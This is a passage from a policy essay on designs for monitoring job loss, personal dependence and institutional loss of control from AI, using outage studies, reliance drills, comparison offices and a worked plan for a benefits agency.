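The same reasoning applies to a city that is thinking of replacing its caseworkers with AI and couldn't rebuild the team afterwards. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the AI works well and the change is worth $10 million, and a 30% chance that it fails and costs the city $12 million. Replacing the team now is worth $3.4 million on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 12). The city could instead keep the team for a trial period, at a cost of $1 million. If the trial showed for certain whether the AI worked, the city would go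 ahead only if it did, and waiting would be worth $6 million on average (0.7 × 10 − 1). If the trial revealed nothing, the city would have wasted the $1 million. The value of waiting therefore depends on how good the monitoring is.

Real monitoring falls between these extremes, and the city has to choose how sensitive to make it. Suppose a strict test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the AI works and detects 50% of failures. Lowering the threshold on the same data gives a sensitive test, which raises a false alarm 20% of the time when the AI works and detects 79% of failures. Missing a failure costs $12 million. A false alarm costs $10 million in lost benefits if the city abandons the AI for good, but $1 million if it instead runs further trials that settle the question.

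| Plan | Average value if an alarm ends the project | Average value if an alarm leads to further trials |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the team now | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Wait, with the strict test | $3.9 million | $4.0 million |
| Wait, with the sensitive test | $3.8 million | $4.9 million |

The sensitive test is clearly better than the strict one if an alarm leads only to further trials, but it is no better if every alarm ends the project, because the benefits lost then offset the failures prevented. There is no special reason to use the usual 5% level in either case. Gerrodette points out that researchers who are choosing between two definite possibilities, and have no reason to fear one error more than the other, should make both errors equally likely. Demanding a 5% chance of a false alarm while accepting a 20% or 50% chance of missing a change treats false alarms as the more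 serious error.

### The case against acting on weak signals

The calculation favours waiting only because failure was fairly likely. If the city were 90% sure that the AI would work, replacing the team immediately would be worth $7.8 million. Waiting would be worth at most $7.5 million with either test, even if alarms led only to further trials. When harm is unlikely, the cost of delay can exceed the losses that monitoring prevents. Delay may also harm people whom AI would have helped, such as applicants who wait longer for housing.

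Precautions can also be irreversible. The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2000 that in environmental policy, the risk of lasting damage is a reason to act early, but the fact that spending on prevention can't be recovered is a reason to wait for better evidence. A government that dismantled a useful AI system after a false alarm might not get its money or its specialists back.

Frequent false alarms also make people less willing to respond to the next alarm. The designers of the hospital system set a strict threshold because they feared that too many would reduce confidence in it. If staff learn that most alerts are false, a more sensitive system may prevent less harm than a strict one.

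Acting on weak signals can also lead institutions to the wrong conclusions. Cecil and colleagues found that the risk of death fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert, but much of the fall came too early for the investigations to have caused it. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem and acted before the letter arrived. Others may have had a run of bad luck that ended by itself, since an alert tends to come when results are at their worst. A government that restricted AI after every alarming quarter would often see the next quarter improve in the same way, and might conclude that a useless restriction had worked.

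## Which monitoring designs would do best?

A comparison group would protect a government from that mistake, because a run of bad luck would end both in the group under the restriction and in the group without it. Monitoring designs differ in whether they have a comparison group, how precise they are, how long a period they cover and what they measure, and few do well on all four. An outage at an AI company, for example, gives a clear comparison between hours with and without AI, but it usually ends before anyone has to change how they work.

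### Taking AI away

Outages show what people do when AI suddenly stops working. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 and compared them with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where people run automated trading programs. On days with an eight-hour disruption to AI coding services, a third fewer operators released new trading programs, and releases rebounded on the third day. Programs already running traded as usual, so the operators relied on AI to write software but not to run it. Releases of non-trading programs didn't fall, which makes a general slowdown an unlikely explanation.

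*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used the same method on investors. Singapore Management University, where they did the research, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023.

These results show that people use AI, but not that they depend on it. If a translator's output falls to its pre-AI level during an outage, she has lost no skill. In a short outage, she might translate nothing because she would rather wait for the AI to return. AI can also leave people with lasting skills. Wu cites research on customer support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down.

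A national ban can last longer than an outage, and other countries provide a comparison group. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on April 1, 2023, and lifted the block late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses data on more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Experienced Italian developers' overall output did not change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce any work on the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose. They may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes before the ban.

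The result was different for share prices. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. Share prices reflect what investors expect over many years, so both results could be right.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT was a weak test of dependence. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people had used it long enough to lose a skill. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, and they could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Easter also limited Kreitmeir and Raschky's comparison to four working days before the ban and four after it began.

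Researchers who plan a withdrawal can choose the timing, the people and the tasks. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to work for four days without language models and keep a diary. The ten who complied, most of them students, postponed tasks and accepted lower standards in their writing. Many felt awkward about asking other people for help, though some found it more useful than AI. One student said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a programming assignment that week.

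A study of ten volunteers can suggest what to measure, but it can't show how common these reactions are. A stronger test would give people the same tasks before and after they adopt AI, without AI both times. The periods without AI would be long enough that people couldn't put off the tasks until they had it back.

### Planting mistakes

A reliance drill leaves the AI switched on but secretly makes its advice worse. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as a test for over-reliance, which it defines as following AI advice on a problem the person would solve better alone. For example, a doctor could alter an AI system's diagnosis and see whether medical students notice.

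Before a drill, the investigators choose a mistake that matters but isn't obvious, and assess the risks. Afterwards they check that nobody was harmed, explain the drill to the participants and correct any over-reliance, starting with a simple warning. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a training environment.

Unlike ordinary override rates, drills that plant wrong AI advice show how carefully staff check the advice, because the investigators know which advice is wrong. Suppose staff decide 200 test cases without AI advice and get 85% right, then decide 200 similar cases with planted wrong advice and get 60% right. The wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17 to 33. Without the 85% figure, investigators couldn't tell whether staff made errors because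 of the advice or because the cases were hard.

Hunter and colleagues propose reliance drills but don't report field results. They compare the drills to phishing simulations, in which companies send employees fake scam emails. In 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues reported on eight months of such simulations with about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Trained employees fell for the emails only about 2 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Reliance drills may likewise be better at measuring a problem than fixing it. Staff who expect a drill may also become unusually careful, start rejecting good advice or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors.

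### Keeping some people without AI

When an organisation introduces a system gradually, the places still waiting for it can serve as a comparison group. In 2007 Indiana hired IBM to replace face-to-face meetings between welfare applicants and caseworkers with websites and call centres. The system had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties when it ended two years later, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) used records of nearly 3 million recipients to compare these counties with the rest. One year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash assistance for families and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

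The design also showed who lost benefits. Automation deterred less needy people from applying, but at renewal it removed needier recipients. An average over both stages would have hidden this difference. Some of the harm persisted, and Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the automated counties four years after the system ended.

Indiana's comparison group lasted only because the rollout stopped partway. An agency that introduces AI everywhere within two years can't use the rollout to detect harm that takes five years to develop, unless it keeps some offices without AI.

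The comparison is weaker when people choose when to adopt. *Coding Beyond Your Training* (Quispe, 2026) followed 5,838 software developers for 28 months and compared those who had begun using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with those who hadn't yet. It estimates that adoption raised output by 41 commits a month. But some developers may have adopted the tool because they were starting a large project, and would have made more commits even without it.

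People who like AI may also refuse to work without it. In early 2025 METR randomly assigned experienced developers' tasks to be done with or without AI, and found that AI made them take 19% longer (interval 2% to 39%). In August it began a second experiment with 57 developers. METR (2026) reports null results for both groups in that experiment, estimating that AI changed completion times by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for developers from the original study and by −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for new recruits.

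METR considers the new data unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 60 tasks and 50% on another 40, for an average of 26%. If developers withhold half of the 40, the measured average falls to 20%.

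METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and tasks that the researchers choose. An employer could also assign whole offices to work with or without AI, so that staff couldn't pick their tasks. But some staff in the offices without AI would probably still use chatbots on their phones, so the comparison would understate AI's effect.

### Following the same people from before adoption

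A panel measures the same people repeatedly, so researchers can't mistake a change in who uses AI for a change in the people themselves. It also measures change more precisely than drawing a fresh sample each time. If people's scores in two rounds have a correlation of 0.8, a panel can measure the average change as precisely as two separate samples, each five times as large.

The most valuable part of a monitoring design is a baseline measured before people adopt AI. Nearly all Scottish children born in 1936 took an intelligence test at age 11, and researchers tested about a thousand of them again at around 70. Janie Corley and colleagues reported in 2010 that those who consumed more caffeine had higher scores in old age, but the association was no longer significant after adjusting for social class and the scores at age 11. Without the childhood test, caffeine might have looked beneficial.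 A study of heavy AI users that begins after they adopted AI lacks this kind of baseline, and those users may have differed from other people all along.

Panels lose members over time, and those who remain may improve at the test through practice. A panel of today's workers can't show whether future workers will learn to do the job without AI, so researchers have to add new entrants every year. They also have to track institutions, because an office can lose its ability to work without AI when skilled staff leave, even if no individual has become less skilled.

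It is too late to collect a baseline from before people began using chatbots, but many institutions have not yet delegated particular decisions to AI and could still measure their performance before they do.

### Linking jobs to hours of AI use

Job losses are easier to study with records of many workers than with tests of a few. Such records could show which firms use AI, as well as the AI hours by occupation that Meng and Chen want published. At a Senate hearing covered by Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), the economist Liya Palagashvili recommended linking firms' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages. She also wanted employers to include workers' occupations in the wage records they already submit.

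Economists could use such a register to compare accountants at firms that use AI heavily with accountants at firms that don't. Demirer and colleagues did something similar for software developers by combining records of the developers' AI use with their output.

A register with millions of workers would make chance errors small, but it wouldn't remove bias, because firms still choose whether to adopt AI. It would also miss workers who use AI through personal accounts. Hours of use may become harder to define. Some developers in METR's experiment struggled to report how long a task took because they worked on something else while AI agents ran.

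### Usage logs and who controls them

AI companies have the most detailed records of how people use AI, and they can analyse those records without employees reading private conversations. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation without identifying details, then groups similar summaries and describes each group. It discards groups with too few users and checks the descriptions for private information before analysts see them.

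A company can protect users further by adding random noise to every figure it publishes. Noise that typically changes a count by about 14 people hardly matters for a group of 10,000, but it would hide a rise from 10 cases to 20. Strong privacy protection therefore interferes most with research on rare harms. Logs also leave out non-users and what people can do once they close the chatbot.

The companies decide who can study their logs and what to publish. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that companies have a commercial incentive to design their own safety evaluations to confirm that a product is ready for release. They expect the evaluation of slow harms to suffer most, because these harms take long to appear and are hard to trace to a cause. Some results from Anthropic's data are unflattering, such as the rising share of potentially disempowering conversations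 in *Who's in Charge?*, but outsiders can't tell what any company has chosen not to publish.

An independent body could reduce this problem by choosing the questions before anyone knows the answers. The company would run the analysis on its own computers and publish the results whatever they were, while auditors checked a sample of the automated ratings with users' consent. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial legal model, since it requires very large online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks.

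### Reports modelled on drug safety

Regulators monitor drugs after approval because trials are too small to reveal every rare side effect. Doctors and patients report suspected harms, and analysts look for symptoms that appear unusually often in reports about one drug. Suppose chatbots were monitored the same way, and 30 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot mentioned a psychotic episode, compared with 100 of 10,000 reports about other chatbots. The reporting ratio would be 3% divided by 1%, or 3. A ratio that high would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't measure risk, because nobody would know how many episodes went unreported.

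This kind of monitoring works best for harms that are rare, sudden and distinctive. In 1999 US health officials recommended suspending a new rotavirus vaccine after only 15 reports of an unusual bowel obstruction, and the manufacturer withdrew it within months. Researchers later put the risk at about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on the market for five years. Heart attacks are common in older people, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had little reason to blame the drug. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a randomised trial found that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

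Growing dependence on AI is more like the heart attacks, because it is gradual and has many other possible causes. Reports could help identify acute crises but would probably miss a slow loss of skill. Such monitoring of AI is rare even in medicine. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release.

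### What exists in late 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) combines three trackers. One follows monthly employment at 25,000 firms, using the same kind of payroll records as Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study. Another collects surveys of AI adoption. The third tracks 12 US indicators for signs that AI is causing explosive economic growth. In May 2026 it rated the evidence as strong for two indicators, mild for three and absent for seven. One of the two was the share of income that goes to owners of capital, which has long been rising. Because this indicator could signal a transformation even if AI had no effect, a break from the earlier trend would be more informative than continued growth.

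The Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey and the St. Louis Fed's quarterly series are useful for tracking adoption, but they can't show whether people could still do the work without AI.

Several US states have begun to collect information about layoffs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes laws in three of them. New York added a question about AI to its mass layoff notices in 2025, and in the following year no employer filed a notice citing AI. Yet Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all the cuts it recorded. The two figures cover different places and kinds of layoff, but the absence of such notices in New York is weak evidence that AI caused no layoffs there, because employers may have answered inaccurately. One employment lawyer told Giella that employers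 needed clearer guidance on what counts.

Connecticut has had a similar requirement since October 2026. California enacted its own on September 30 (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). From July 2027, employers in California will have to give notice when AI causes mass layoffs, and the state will publish a quarterly summary. Layoff notices will still leave out jobs that employers never fill.

A broader New York bill would also cover hiring, requiring businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In August its sponsors were still calling on the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). In Congress, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add questions about AI to federal surveys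 and create a research hub in the Labor Department. Firms could voluntarily share data on their adoption of AI, but they would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Roll Call reported in July that senators were still seeking support for the bill.

All these laws and bills concern work. None of them would test people's performance without AI or record who controls an institution's decisions.

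### Matching designs to worries

The table rates how well each design could detect the three changes if run competently. A poor rating means that a null result would offer little reassurance.

| Design | Job loss | Personal dependence | Institutional loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outages and bans | Poor: too short for employers to change staffing | Fair: reveal reliance, but need a baseline to show lost ability | Fair: show whether an institution can keep working |
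| Planned tests without AI | Poor: measure ability, not employment | Good, if a baseline exists from before adoption | Good for showing whether staff could take work back |
| Reliance drills | Poor | Fair: measure uncritical acceptance | Good for showing whether human approval is a real check |
| Offices kept without AI | Good within one organisation | Good for as long as the offices stay without AI | Good for outcomes such as successful appeals |
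| Panels from before adoption | Fair: usually too small for single occupations | Good, if they include tests without AI | Fair, if they follow institutions as well as people |
| Linked registers | Good, though firms choose whether to adopt | Poor | Poor: record who has a job, not who decides |
| Usage logs | Poor | Fair: show signs of reliance during use | Poor: rarely show what an institution does with AI's advice |
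| Safety reports | Poor | Poor for gradual loss, better for sudden crises | Poor |

### Why publish thresholds in advance?

Research on Italy's ChatGPT ban shows how much a result can depend on the analysis. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half on the first two working days. Their 2024 version, which covers more than four times as many users and measures output differently, found no systematic fall among experienced developers and a rise among novices. The later analysis may well be better, but people could cite whichever version supports their view that ChatGPT is essential or harmful. If researchers publish their plan for the main analysis before they have the data, readers can check whether the results influenced the choice of method.

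In Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector*, Massenkoff and McCrory say they published Anthropic's exposure measure to lay the groundwork for measuring AI's effects before large ones appeared, because analyses designed afterwards may be less reliable.

Publishing a threshold also makes it harder for either side of a dispute to change its demands later, and agreeing on a response in advance saves time. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a Senate bill under which unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%. The trigger would apply whatever the cause, so nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible. But AI could eliminate many jobs gradually without unemployment ever reaching 8.5%, so the bill would work better as a safety net than as a warning system.

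People can game a threshold they know about. For example, if an agency would lose its AI system when staff scored below 80% on a test, managers might coach staff on the test cases. The agency should publish the rule but keep the cases and dates secret. It should also be able to correct a bad rule, as long as it explains the change and applies it only to future results.

### A plan for a benefits agency

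Suppose an agency has 40 offices with 50 caseworkers each, and every caseworker decides 10 housing benefit applications a week, so the agency decides 20,000 a week. The agency plans to let AI recommend decisions for caseworkers to approve. An audit office independent of both the agency and the AI supplier runs the monitoring, and the supplier's contract gives the auditors access to usage logs.

To set a baseline, the auditors record waiting times, refusals, successful appeals and the number of people who lose benefits at renewal for a year before the rollout. Indiana's experience is a reason to count new applications and renewals separately. Caseworkers also decide a set of test files for which experts have agreed on the right answers, and they get 85% right.

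Staff and applicants help choose what to measure. In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) recommend starting with the concerns of people outside the technical team and turning each one into behaviour that evaluators can observe. For example, if applicants worry that nobody reads their files, the auditors can test whether caseworkers notice a missing document.

The auditors also need to know who can change the results. Each week, caseworkers decide a random 1% of applications, or 200, without AI, including cases the AI would otherwise have closed before a person saw them. When elected officials change an eligibility rule, the auditors measure how long decisions take to follow it. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum requirements for human participation in high-stakes decisions. Here, the agency could guarantee every applicant an appeal to people who can overrule the AI.

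**Comparison offices.** A public lottery assigns 20 offices to receive AI in the first year, 10 to receive it in the third, and 10 to go without it for at least five years. As in a medical trial, an independent board can end the comparison early if applicants in one group are clearly worse off.

**Unassisted tests.** Every six months, caseworkers in all the offices decide new test files without AI. Suppose that offices' average scores usually drift from their baselines with a standard deviation of 4 points, for reasons unrelated to AI. With 20 offices in each group, the standard error of the difference is

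4 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 1.3 points.

The agency decides that a 5-point fall would matter, because it would mean 1,000 more wrong decisions a week if the AI became unavailable. It sets the alarm at an estimated fall of 2.5 points relative to the comparison offices. In any one round, this gives a false alarm about 2% of the time and detects a true 5-point fall about 98% of the time. Once only the 10 long-term comparison offices remain, the false alarm rate for the first 20 AI offices rises to about 5% and the detection rate falls to about 95%.

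The agency publishes the alarm thresholds and its planned responses before the rollout. In the reliance drills, supervisors stop any wrong decision before it reaches an applicant.

| Measurement | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | Estimated fall of 2.5 points relative to comparison offices | Retest within a month, and introduce one day a week without AI if the result recurs |
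| Accuracy when AI gives planted wrong advice | More than 15 points below accuracy without AI | Caseworkers record their own decision before they see the AI's |
| Benefits stopped at renewal but restored on appeal | 20% more than in comparison offices | Caseworkers handle renewals without AI until auditors find the cause |
| Annual test of taking the work back | Fewer than 80% of the decisions made before AI, or accuracy below 80% | No further staff cuts, and new training until the office passes |

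Once a year, the auditors choose one AI office at random and switch its system off for eight weeks, so that staff take the work back. Four days would be too short, because staff could postpone difficult cases, as the Korean volunteers did. Neighbouring offices take over any backlog so that applicants don't have to wait, but the auditors count those cases as undecided.

The test measures the office's capacity as well as its skill. If the agency has cut the office from 50 caseworkers to 30, the remaining staff can decide only 300 of the 500 weekly applications at the old pace. That is 60% of the office's former output, so it fails even if every caseworker is as skilled as before. At that pace, it needs at least 40 trained caseworkers to pass. The agency should therefore run the first test before it cuts any posts, while the people who could take the work back are still there.
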